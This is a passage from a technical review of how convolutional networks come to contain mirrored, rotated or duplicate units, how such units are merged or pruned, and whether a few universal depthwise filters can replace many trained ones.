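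Researchers have found equivariance to quarter turns in early layers. One experiment trained a small seven-layer network on six classes of handwritten digits in three versions: upright digits, randomly rotated digits with their usual labels, and rotated digits whose labels included the angle. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance and about the same for all three versions. The network therefore didn't need to see rotated digits to learn rotated versions of its features, probably because the strokes of upright digits already run in many directions.

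Bruintjes and colleagues' findings on training are less relevant to copies than they first appear, because both experiments measured equivariance to shifts of the image. Random crops and a mixed set of augmentations (altered versions of the training images) increased equivariance in the middle and later layers of a ResNet-44, but the equivariance and invariance scores were the same, so units matched themselves and not shifted copies. Narrower networks had more equivariance than wider ones, which the researchers take as a sign that equivariance comes from a need to compress. The experiments don't show whether a narrower network learns a more complete set of curve detectors.

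Bruintjes and colleagues also found more equivariance in the intermediate layers of four convolutional networks than in those of two transformer-like ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gruver and colleagues, who compared final outputs under tiny transformations, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues used shifts of up to 32 pixels and quarter turns. In their tests, the network with the most rotation equivariance after its final pooling step was a vision transformer.

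Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a more negative conclusion. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and found that equivariance in the layers did not grow after a small initial jump, although the final layers became more invariant. However, their main measure compares each channel only with itself, so even a layer of perfect rotated copies would score badly. The result is therefore evidence against units that ignore rotation, but it does not count against families of rotated copies.

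### Does a symmetrical network need symmetrical layers?

A classifier that gives a picture and its mirror image the same scores could in principle do so in many ways. Bökman and Kahl asked when it must contain mirrored copies. Part of the answer comes from the ReLU. If $A$ and $B$ are invertible matrices and

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

then $A$ and $B$ are equal, and all they can do is reorder the values and multiply them by positive numbers. So if flipping the picture acts on a layer as a matrix both before and after the ReLU, it must swap units with their twins or leave them in place, apart from scaling. A map that mixes units, like the one in the two-pixel example, can work only for a restricted range of inputs.

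The layers don't have to be symmetrical in this sense, though, and Bökman and Kahl give several counterexamples. The simplest is a network that reads only the left-hand input and then multiplies the result by zero. Its output is always zero, so the network as a whole is symmetrical, but its first layer isn't. Setting the useless weights to zero makes that layer symmetrical too.

A more interesting case is a network that has to compute $|x|$, the size of a number regardless of its sign. Two units can do it exactly:

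$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

These units are transformed copies because changing the sign of $x$ swaps them. A network with only one unit can use $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and give the correct output for positive numbers. If its layers had to be symmetrical, that unit's output could not depend on the sign of $x$ and would have to be zero. A network with too few units can therefore perform better with an incomplete family of copies.

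The data can also make copies unnecessary. Suppose every picture that contains a left-pointing shape also contains the shape's mirror image. A network then needs only one of the two detectors, and it will still treat each picture and its mirror image alike.

Bökman and Kahl nevertheless conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric image data come close to having symmetrical layers. Their argument starts from an earlier conjecture that networks trained on the same data are usually nearly the same once someone reorders their units:

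1. Take a trained network and flip all its kernels from left to right.
2. If mirrored pictures are equally common in the data, training could just as easily have produced this flipped network.
3. By the earlier conjecture, reordering the units of the flipped network should bring it close to the original.
4. If the reordering swaps units in pairs, each kernel is then close to the mirror image of its counterpart, which is the symmetry rule for mirrored copies.

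To test this, they averaged the weights of a network with those of its flipped and reordered version. If the copies are exact, averaging should not reduce accuracy. They report the drop in accuracy relative to the mean of the two networks, after correcting for the weaker signals that averaging produces.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Relative loss after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | No flipped pictures | 87.9% | 5.0% |
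| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Flipped pictures | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Flipped pictures and reward for equal scores | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Flipped pictures | 76.1% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Flipped pictures and reward for equal scores | 75.4% | 0.5% |

The networks trained to give equal scores come very close to exact symmetry, but the evidence for ordinary training is more mixed. Averaging two separately trained VGG11 networks loses 5.1%, hardly more than averaging one with its own mirror image. Averaging a ResNet-50 with its mirror image loses about 3 percentage points, compared with 20 for two separate networks in earlier work. Four ResNet-50s trained without labels lost between 8% and 17%, although their training included mirrored pictures. Three of them gave more similar outputs for a picture and its mirror image than the ordinary classifier did, so symmetry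 in the output is a poor guide to how exact the copies are.

### The 2026 theorem and its assumptions

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if a network is equivariant from input to output and its parameters are identifiable, then every layer is also equivariant under some transformation of its units. Parameters are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by a change that cancels out between layers, such as reordering the units. The theorem also holds when some units are inactive or redundant, as long as the network without them is identifiable.

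The main step of the proof is to flip the first-layer weights of a classifier whose output doesn't change when its input is mirrored. The network still computes the same function, so by identifiability the flipped weights must be the original weights in a new order, perhaps rescaled. The first layer therefore already contained the mirror image of each of its filters. Tracing the reordering through the network shows that the other layers are symmetric too.

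Ordinary image classifiers don't meet the assumptions, for several reasons:

- Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some activation functions, including tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. For deep ReLU networks it is an open problem.
- The theorem does not cover skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers in networks such as ResNet.
- The theorem requires exact symmetry for every input, while real classifiers are only roughly symmetrical under mirroring and hardly at all under rotation. AlexNet's error rate of 75% on turned pictures is an example.

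The theorem can't explain the ten curve detectors of InceptionV1, because that network uses ReLUs and was trained on mostly upright photographs. It makes mirrored copies less surprising, but it gives no estimate of how closely they should match when the symmetry is only approximate.

The problem with ReLU-like functions appears in trained networks. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and rewarded mirror symmetry during the second half of training. With tanh, the 64 first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or had a mirrored twin, sometimes with its sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, many filters in a network trained to reproduce its input had a negated copy instead. For both ReLU and GELU, $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)=x$, so such a pair can pass a signal through unchanged. The negated copies may therefore arise because they bypass the activation function,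 not because of any symmetry in the images.

### Where the symmetry comes from

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, looked for symmetry in the average of all the kernels in a layer. They scaled this average kernel to a standard size, $\hat K$, and computed

$$S=1-\frac{1}{2\cdot 7}\sum_{T}\lVert T(\hat K)-\hat K\rVert$$

where $T$ runs over the seven rotations and reflections of a square other than doing nothing. A score of 1 means perfect symmetry. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365, the average kernels scored high in most layers after the first. They did not in an untrained VGG-16, so the symmetry comes from training. It was also weaker in a VGG-16 trained to count heads.

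A complete family of rotated kernels would have a symmetrical average, but so would symmetrical kernels without any copies, or unrelated kernels whose differences cancel out. So the study is better evidence that layers have no overall preference for one direction than that they contain families. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetry helps when turning a picture leaves its label unchanged. But a network trained on house numbers, where turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, also scored high in most layers.

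They found that adding mirrored pictures to the training data increased the symmetry, while drastically shrinking a network seemed to reduce it. The second result fits the $|x|$ example, in which a network with too few units loses a copy. Bruintjes and colleagues found the opposite for narrower networks, but the two studies measured different things, and a moderately narrow network may still have spare units.

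Augmentation does have one guaranteed effect, but it applies to the average prediction of many networks. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) considers randomly initialised networks trained on randomly rotated pictures. If the starting weights favour no orientation and the architecture can represent every rotated kernel, each trained network is as likely as its rotated version. The average prediction over all possible networks is therefore equivariant from the start of training onward. In a test with 1,000 small networks trained on digits, their averaged prediction was the same for a mean of 3.97 of each picture's four orientations. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which were not in the training data, the mean was 3.89.

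An individual network can still favour some orientations, as long as other networks favour the rest. To get from this result to copies inside one network, we need something like Bökman and Kahl's third step: the network and its transformed version must be nearly the same network with its units reordered. Augmentation doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes the two versions equally likely.

The rotated curve detectors therefore most plausibly arise because curves and edges occur in many orientations in upright photographs, and later units need information about which orientation is present. Rotation symmetry in the classifier is a less plausible explanation. Mirrored snout detectors have a further explanation, because a mirrored dog is still a dog and ImageNet training often includes mirrored pictures.

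### What "near-identical" covers

The averaging test indicates how much the differences between mirrored twins matter. If the reordering swaps units in pairs, averaging turns each pair into exact mirror images. In the ResNet-50 trained on flipped pictures, averaging reduced accuracy to 72.5%, from a mean of about 75% for the original and its flipped version. It is reasonable to call the twins copies, but replacing them with exact copies would make the network less accurate unless it was retrained.

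Families of rotated units can also have missing members, as the curve family does, although combinations of units may fill some of the gaps. One possible reason for a gap is that different orientations often occur together. A cup or a wheel contains curves in many orientations, so a later unit can often recognise it even if one orientation has no unit of its own.

Uneven spacing is a milder problem. Suppose three neighbouring detectors prefer 0°, 30° and 75°. Turning the picture by 36° moves a curve from the first detector's preferred angle to 6° past the second's, and no reordering of the units reproduces this exactly. The responses may still share one shape, in which case a single account of how the units work covers them all, with a separate angle for each unit instead of one step size.

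Differences in wiring can be harder to spot, because units with similar responses may have different weights. One cause of these differences is how layers handle the edge of the image. Alsallakh and colleagues found sharp drops in symmetry at layers that move their kernels two pixels at a time. At the usual image width of 224 pixels, these kernels cover the border of zeros around their input only at the top and left, and they become lopsided to compensate. The asymmetry largely disappears when the border is even on all sides. Bökman and Kahl saw a related effect when they changed the width to 225 pixels, which lets these layers treat left and right alike. In the ResNet-50 they trained with a reward for equal scores, the loss from averaging fell from 0.5% to less than 0.01%.

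Duplicate units in the previous layer can also cause differences. If two line detectors in that layer are interchangeable, one curve detector may take input from the first while its rotated copy takes input from the counterpart of the second. The two curve detectors would respond in the same way, but comparing their kernels one by one would show a mismatch unless the duplicates were merged first.

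## How are duplicate units merged inside a trained network?

A researcher can merge exact duplicates by removing one unit and adding its outgoing weights to the other's, but this doesn't work for rotated copies. Exact duplicates are rare in trained networks, so most methods also merge units that are only similar. It then matters how similar the units are and how much merging them degrades the network.

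### The algebra of a merge

Take two units that feed the same later unit. In this section $x$ is the list of inputs they receive at one position, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their incoming weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their constants (called biases), and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their outgoing weights. Together they contribute

$$z=a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x+b_1)+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x+b_2)$$

If two ReLU units with outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same incoming weights and bias, their outputs are equal, so one unit with outgoing weight $a_1+a_2$ can replace both.

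With ReLU, two units can also be merged when $w_2=c\,w_1$ and $b_2=c\,b_1$ for some positive number $c$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, unit 2's activation is always $c$ times unit 1's, so the merged unit needs the outgoing weight $a_1+c\,a_2$. A negative $c$ doesn't work, because the two units are then active on different images, like the pairs of opposite-sign edge filters.

*Neuron Merging* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proved that the exact rule does not extend beyond this case. For example, suppose a third unit's incoming weights are the sum of two other units' weights. If those two units compute −1 and 0.5 before the ReLU, the third computes −0.5 and outputs zero, but the other two outputs add up to 0.5.

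For near-duplicates with equal biases, the merge causes an error. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the error is at most

$$|a_2|\,\big|(w_1-w_2)\cdot x\big|\;\le\;|a_2|\,\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. Let $w_1=(1,2)$, $w_2=(1.1,1.9)$, $a_1=0.5$, $a_2=0.3$ and $x=(2,1)$, with both biases zero. Unit 1 outputs 4 and unit 2 outputs 4.1, so the later unit receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4.1 = 3.23. After the merge it receives 0.8 × 4 = 3.20. The error is 0.03, and the bound is 0.3 × 0.141 × 2.236, or about 0.095. Deleting unit 2 without adding its outgoing weight to unit 1 would leave only 2.00, an error 41 times as large.

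The same procedure fails badly on a vertical and a horizontal edge detector:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

On a patch with a white left half (ones) and a black right half (zeros), $V$ gives 2 and $H$ gives 0. On a patch with a white top half and a black bottom half, $V$ gives 0 and $H$ gives 2. Suppose a later unit detects both kinds of edge, with a weight of 0.5 from each detector, so that it receives 1 from either patch. If we merge $H$ into $V$, it receives 2 from the vertical edge and 0 from the horizontal one. Another later unit, which distinguishes the two edges with weights of +1 and −1, has a weight of 0 after the merge and receives nothing from either patch. We can see the problem from the bound, which is 2 for the first later unit, twice the original signal.

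### Merging from the weights alone

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this bound into a method. The length of $x$ doesn't depend on which pair of units one merges, so it drops out of the comparison, and the method needs no images. They score each pair by

$$s_{ij}=\langle a_j^2\rangle\,\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is the average over all later units. The method then works as follows:

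1. Compute the score for every pair in the layer.
2. Take the pair with the lowest score, delete unit $j$, and add its outgoing weights to those of unit $i$.
3. Update the scores that involve unit $i$ and repeat.

Before comparing units, Srinivas and Babu scale each unit's incoming weights to length one and move the scale factor into the outgoing weights, which lets them detect units whose incoming weights are positive multiples of each other. A low score can mean that two units are similar, but it can also mean that unit $j$ has small outgoing weights and little effect, so merged pairs may not be duplicates.

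They tested only fully connected layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 99.06%, they reduced a layer of 500 units:

| Units removed | Merging | Deleting units with small weights | Deleting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

On ImageNet, the method could remove a smaller share of units without a large loss of accuracy. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, removing 700 units from the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy from 57.84% to 57.68%, but removing 2,800 lowered it to 48.16%. In a toy network with 20 hidden units, the method failed entirely when Srinivas and Babu did not add the outgoing weights.

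Kim and colleagues extended merging to convolutional layers. They choose which filters to delete by an ordinary criterion, such as the size of the weights. For each deleted filter, they find the remaining filter with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is above a threshold, they multiply the deleted filter's outgoing kernels by the ratio of the two filters' lengths and add the result to the remaining filter's outgoing kernels.

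Modern networks add a complication called batch normalisation. This step subtracts a unit's average $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another learned number $\beta$. Two identical filters can therefore end up with different activations. If one filter is $s$ times another, their outputs after this step are related by

$$y_2=S\,y_1+B,\qquad S=s\,\frac{\gamma_2\,\sigma_1}{\gamma_1\,\sigma_2}$$

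The next layer can absorb the factor $S$ but not the offset $B$, because a ReLU follows. So Kim and colleagues look for a partner with a similar direction and a small offset.

The table gives their results from deleting the filters with the smallest weights, without retraining. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network and data | Removed | Original accuracy | After deletion | After merging |
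|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64% of weights | 93.7% | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 44% of weights | 73.3% | 67.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 10% of filters | 73.3% | 62.1% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 30% of filters | 73.3% | 12.5% | 35.6% |

Merging beats deletion every time, but this is poor evidence that the networks contain duplicates. Kim and colleagues measured each filter's similarity to its nearest neighbour in ResNet-56, a narrow network trained on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the similarity was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so most filters were 73 to 84 degrees away from even their nearest neighbour. They still got the best accuracy by merging every deleted filter whose similarity was above 0.15. Merges like these probably help mainly by keeping the next layer's input at roughly its usual strength.

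One way to get exact merges is to create the duplicates first. *RED++* (2021) reduces the number of distinct weight values in a network, which makes some filters identical, and then merges those filters. All the error comes from reducing the number of weight values.

### Merging units with similar activations

Comparing weights misses units that respond alike despite having different input weights, such as units that take input from different members of a duplicate pair. Comparing activations finds these units but requires images.

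Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, designed such a method for combining two networks into one. They put the units of both networks' corresponding layers into one pool, measure how strongly each pair's activations correlate over a set of unlabelled images, and repeatedly match the most correlated pair. A matched pair can come from the same network. If the two activations are $f_1$ and $f_2$, the merged unit computes their average, and the next layer uses this average in place of both:

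$$a_1f_1+a_2f_2\;\approx\;(a_1+a_2)\,\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}$$

This is the basic merge again, with the average in place of one of the units. (Correlation ignores scale, so a pair with $f_2=3f_1$ would count as a perfect match although the formula is then wrong in general.)

The amount of merging within each network roughly indicates how much duplication it contains. Stoica and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks, widened eightfold, on different halves of CIFAR-100, then combined each pair. The combined network did best when they allowed more than 80% of the merges to be within one network. Allowing such merges made no difference when the networks were less than four times the normal width. It also made no difference for ResNet-50 networks trained on different sets of 200 ImageNet classes, and the researchers conclude that the ResNet-50 networks probably contain far fewer redundant features.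 This fits the earlier finding that groups of identical units appear only in sufficiently wide networks.

Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, went back to comparing weights but merged whole clusters at once. They group filters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters whose members lie close to their average, and replace each cluster with that average. They call this folding. Its main problem is that averaging weakens the signal. If $n$ units each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average has a variance of

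$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Merging four units with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.625, and this reduction accumulates from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues correct it by rescaling the merged units. They estimate the correction from either the weights or a batch of synthetic images generated with the network.

*MIS-HCC* (2026) clusters channels in networks that outline structures in medical images. It averages the next layer's weights for the channels in each cluster, but they should be summed, according to the algebra above. For four exact duplicates, averaging makes their combined contribution a quarter of what it should be, unless another step restores the scale.

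Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Less, Fold More*, compared folding with deletion in theory and in more than 1,000 trained networks. Deleting $n$ filters moves their weights to zero. Merging them into one moves them to their average $\mu$, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert w_i\rVert^2-n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

Merging never changes the weights more in total than deletion does, but this comparison lets merging keep one more unit. The theorem holds for any set of filters, including random ones, so it can't be used to determine whether a network contains copies. In experiments on networks of equal size, merging usually preserved more accuracy than deletion, especially at moderate to high compression. The advantage shrank or reversed at very low compression and under some training settings.

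Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, replaced the one-to-one match with a regression. They run 128 unlabelled images through the original network and find the numbers $B_{hk}$ that best predict each original unit $h$ from the remaining units $k$. The new kernels into a later unit $o$ are

$$K'_{k\to o}=\sum_h B_{hk}\,K_{h\to o}$$

If a removed unit has an exact duplicate among the remaining ones, the regression can give that duplicate a weight of 1 and every other unit a weight of 0, which is the basic merge. Usually it gives weight to many units instead. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing 65% of the channels in each layer reduced accuracy to 17.6%, and the regression raised it to 84.8%. The remaining units therefore predict most of what the next layers need from the removed ones, but a weighted sum of fifty units can do that even if none of them is a copy. With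 the regression in place, deletion even outperformed folding on 72 versions of CLIP, a vision transformer trained with images and text.

Using images to merge units seems to matter most when few units remain. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) found this in small networks that use the S-shaped sigmoid function, for which the positive-multiple rule doesn't hold. On pictures of clothing, merging from the weights alone worked well at moderate compression, but merging with data did better at high compression.

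### Removing 102 units from AlexNet

These studies measure accuracy and rarely examine which features disappear. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) did examine this in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, although they deleted units instead of merging them. They scored each filter by how much the network's accuracy fell without it, deleted the lowest-scoring filter, and repeated the process.

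Abbasi-Asl and Yu could delete 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer before accuracy fell from 57% to 54%, a relative loss of about 5%. To see what the filters detected, they ran a million image patches through the network and looked at the nine that activated each filter most. They sorted all 256 filters by hand into 30 groups of similar-looking filters. The deletion procedure tended to keep at least one filter from each group, and they concluded that it had removed redundant ones.

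But random deletion would also usually leave at least one filter in each group. The groups have 8.5 filters on average. Deleting 102 filters at random would remove all of a given group of eight less than 0.1% of the time, and all of a given group of three only about 6% of the time. The result would be more convincing if the study had compared its procedure with random deletion, or tested whether the surviving filter in a group could replace the others.

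Colour filters made up 17 of the first 20 filters deleted in the first layer and 14 of the first 20 in the second. Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer that shape is often more important than colour for recognising objects. This is plausible, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many colour filters each layer has, which they don't report. If two-thirds of the second layer's filters respond to colour, deleting 20 filters at random would remove about 13 colour filters.

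The loss was also uneven across the 1,000 classes. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu compressed the second layer, accuracy fell by no more than 3% in 49% of the classes. When they compressed the fifth layer instead, only 37% of the classes stayed within that limit. Overall accuracy can hide such losses. If removing a filter lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points in each of two classes, the average over 1,000 classes falls by only 0.06 points.

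Abbasi-Asl and Yu therefore also calculated the score separately for each class. In the fifth layer, one filter responds to smooth elliptical curves. Removing it harms recognition of classes such as arch bridges and soup bowls the most, and classes such as mailbags and altars the least. Another filter matters most for classes that contain the heads of insects or birds, and a third for long objects such as oboes and banjos. The three examples were hand-picked from the layer's most important filters, but in each, the classes match the patches that activate the filter. A score can also be negative, which means the network recognises the class better without the filter.

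### What deletion and merging are evidence of

The AlexNet study shows that the network could do without 102 filters, which is different from showing that those filters had copies among the other 154. A filter may be dispensable because it is rarely active, because later layers give it little weight, or because the test doesn't depend on it. To find duplicates, it helps to try both operations on the same pair of units:

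| Deleting unit 2 | Merging unit 2 into unit 1 | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Unit 1 carries nearly the same signal |
| Harmful | Harmful | Unit 2 does something that unit 1 can't replace |
| Harmless | Harmless | The test hardly depends on unit 2, whether or not it has a copy |
| Harmless | Harmful | Unit 2 contributes little, and unit 1 now sends a different signal through its weights |

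Only the first row is good evidence of duplication, and even that should be treated with caution because the similarities in ResNet-56 are low. As a control, a researcher could merge unit 2 into several randomly chosen units. If those merges do as little harm as merging it into unit 1, the low harm is not evidence that units 1 and 2 are duplicates.

### Units with a backup

Importance scores measured by removing one unit at a time can badly underestimate units that have duplicates. Suppose two duplicate units each add 3 points to the score for "dog", and "dog" leads the next class by 5 points in each of a set of dog photographs. Removing just one unit leaves "dog" 2 points ahead and doesn't change accuracy, so both units get an importance score of zero. Deleting every unit with an importance score of zero would remove both, which would put "dog" 1 point behind and make the network get every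 photograph wrong.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu recomputed the importance scores after each deletion. This avoids deleting both duplicates, because the second one's score rises sharply once the first is gone.

Removing units one at a time can also make them look more important than they are. In the earlier example of two duplicates with outgoing weights of +101 and −100, removing either one does great damage, although together they contribute almost nothing.

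Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, separate how much a part contributes from whether another part could replace it, which a single importance score mixes up. A common measure of contribution is the Shapley value, the average improvement a part brings when the parts are added one by one in every possible order. In the dog example, whichever duplicate is added first brings all the improvement, so each has a Shapley value of one half. *MinShap* takes the minimum over the orders instead of the average. The minimum is zero for both duplicates, which correctly marks each one as replaceable.

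Zheng and Raskutti give the example of a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second a third, and the third the outcome. Once the third is known, the first two add nothing, yet their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the third. Zheng and Raskutti explain how the method could apply to units or autoencoder features inside a network, but they focus on selecting variables in statistics. A minimum of zero for both duplicates still doesn't mean that both can be removed.

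To avoid this problem, Shu (2026), in *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning*, chooses the units to keep as a set. The method starts with the unit whose activation varies most. It then repeatedly adds the unit with the most variance that the units already chosen can't predict. If only one unit has been chosen so far, a candidate with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$ to that unit scores

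$$v\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Suppose units A and B each have a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.95, while unit C has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with both. After the method chooses A, B scores only 0.39 and C scores 1, so the method keeps A and C. Ranking by variance alone would keep A and B.

Shu tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing the same share of channels from each of 32 layers. Every selection method was followed by the same compensation, a regression like that of Tang and colleagues and then an update of the batch normalisation. With 30% of the channels removed, accuracy was 59.8% when they were chosen by individual variance and 65.4% when they were chosen as a set. With 40% removed, the figures were 43.1% and 53.9%. Set-based selection still needed compensation. In a separate run with 40% removed, its accuracy was 0.2% before compensation and 50.2% after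 it.

The set-based method's advantage depends on the network. In a comparison of six networks at 40% removal, it beat selection by weight size in four, by 4 to 33 percentage points. It did worse by 2.7 points in MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and by 10.7 points in Swin-T, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image.

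## Can thousands of spatial filters be replaced by a handful?

Merging reduces the number of units, but a network can also be simplified by keeping every unit and making many of them share one spatial pattern. In networks built from depthwise separable convolutions, which many modern convolutional networks use, researchers found that eight 7×7 patterns can replace tens of thousands of trained ones with a moderate loss of accuracy.

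### Depthwise separable convolution

An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate kernel for every pair of earlier and later channels. Each kernel determines both where the later unit looks and how strongly it depends on the earlier one. A depthwise separable convolution splits this into two steps:

1. The depthwise step slides one kernel over each channel's map and keeps the channels apart: $y_c=K_c*x_c$.
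2. The pointwise step mixes the channels at each position, without looking at neighbouring positions: $z_o=\sum_c W_{co}\,y_c$.

An ordinary layer with $C$ input channels, $C$ output channels and $k\times k$ kernels has $k^2C^2$ weights, while a separable one has $k^2C+C^2$. For 96 channels and 7×7 kernels, the ordinary layer has 451,584 weights and the separable one has 13,920.

Together, the two steps connect channel $c$ to channel $o$ through the kernel $W_{co}K_c$. All the kernels leaving one channel therefore have the same spatial pattern and differ only in strength. Someone looking for repeated patterns has 96 kernels to examine instead of 9,216.

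An ordinary kernel can also blend several patterns. Suppose, in one dimension, that a later unit uses both a blurred version of a map, from the kernel (1, 2, 1), and the map's edges, from (−1, 0, 1). An ordinary layer can learn the sum of the two kernels, (0, 2, 2), which looks like neither. This may be why Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, saw clear patterns in random samples of depthwise kernels but none in samples from ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet.

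Ordinary networks contain some of this repetition. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) found that in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, the kernels within one filter are often versions of a single "blueprint". But finding the blueprint takes a calculation for each filter, whereas the patterns in depthwise kernels are visible without one.

### From clusters to a hypothesis

*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reported that depthwise kernels in layers that shrink the feature map usually resemble Gaussians, smooth bumps that blur an image. *Neural Echos* (2024) compared depthwise kernels with the receptive fields of cells in the mammalian retina.

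*Unveiling the Unseen* went further by sorting more than a million trained kernels of each of two sizes, 5×5 and 7×7. For each size, an autoencoder compressed every kernel to a single number between 0 and 1 and then reconstructed the kernel from it. The researchers decoded numbers from across that range and named the patterns they saw. For 7×7 kernels they named ten:

- Two have a centre of one sign and a surround of the other. They resemble a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one.
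- Four resemble its first derivative, with opposite signs on opposite sides. They run horizontally or vertically, in either sign.
- Two resemble its second derivative.
- Two are crosses.

The match was closest in ConvNeXt V2. In its Tiny version, 97% of the kernels fitted some point in the range, compared with 81% in HorNet Tiny, which has quite different blocks, and 57% in ConvMixer. The test was fairly lenient, since a 7×7 kernel passed with a cosine similarity just above 0.7. At 0.7, the pattern accounts for only 49% of the variation in the kernel's weights.

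Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have more recognisable kernels, but their figures are mixed. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is more accurate than Tiny (86.3% against 83.0%), yet only 82% of its kernels were recognised. The cross-shaped kernels are also unexplained. They become more common in later layers of ConvNeXt V2 and make up almost all the recognised kernels in the last one. Adding a horizontal Gaussian ridge to a vertical one gives a similar shape, but the real crosses have a stronger centre.

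Because the same patterns recurred at every depth, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues made a broader claim in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (AAAI 2025). They propose that some sets of filters are general for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend towards these sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

This goes against a common view that later layers are specialised. In an influential 2014 experiment, Jason Yosinski's team split ImageNet into man-made and natural classes, trained a network on one half, and froze some of its layers in a new network for the other half. Accuracy fell as they transferred more layers. Babaiee and colleagues repeated this with ConvNeXt Tiny, but transferred only the depthwise filters:

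| Frozen depthwise filters | Accuracy on natural classes |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.9% |
| All layers, from the man-made classes | 86.9% |
| The same filters, shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Filters from the first three layers only, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

The shuffling result is striking because it means a filter from an early layer works about as well in a late one. But the comparison with the 2014 work is uneven. The depthwise filters have about 325,000 weights, roughly 1% of the network's 28 million, and training could adapt nearly all the others, whereas in 2014 Yosinski's team froze entire layers. When Babaiee and colleagues froze all 49 convolutional layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, it kept 92.5% of its accuracy, so depthwise filters don't explain all of the difference from the 2014 results.

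They also moved filters between datasets. On Oxford Pets, which has fewer than 4,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, the small ConvNeXt Femto reached 36.3% accuracy with ordinary training. With frozen filters from a network trained on food photographs, it reached 61.9%. The team concludes that larger datasets give better filters, which holds for most pairs. However, filters learned from 50,000 hand-drawn sketches gave 63.9% on the pets, while those from ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, gave 56.0%.

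### The search for eight filters

The hypothesis didn't specify how many filters a general set needs. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, searched for the smallest set that would still work:

1. Collect the 7×7 depthwise filters from every layer of many trained networks. Subtract each filter's average weight and scale the result to length one.
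2. Train an autoencoder to compress each filter to one number between 0 and 1.
3. Decode 50 evenly spaced numbers, which gives 50 candidate filters.
4. Replace every filter in a trained network with the closest match of the form $a f'+b$, where $f'$ is a candidate and $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen for that filter.
5. Try removing each candidate in turn, discard the one whose removal reduces accuracy least, and repeat.
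6. Take the ten best candidates, sample four more near each of them, and run the removal again.

The fit in step 4 is simple because each candidate has an average of zero and a length of one. For a trained filter $f$, the best values are

$$a=\langle f',f\rangle,\qquad b=\bar f$$

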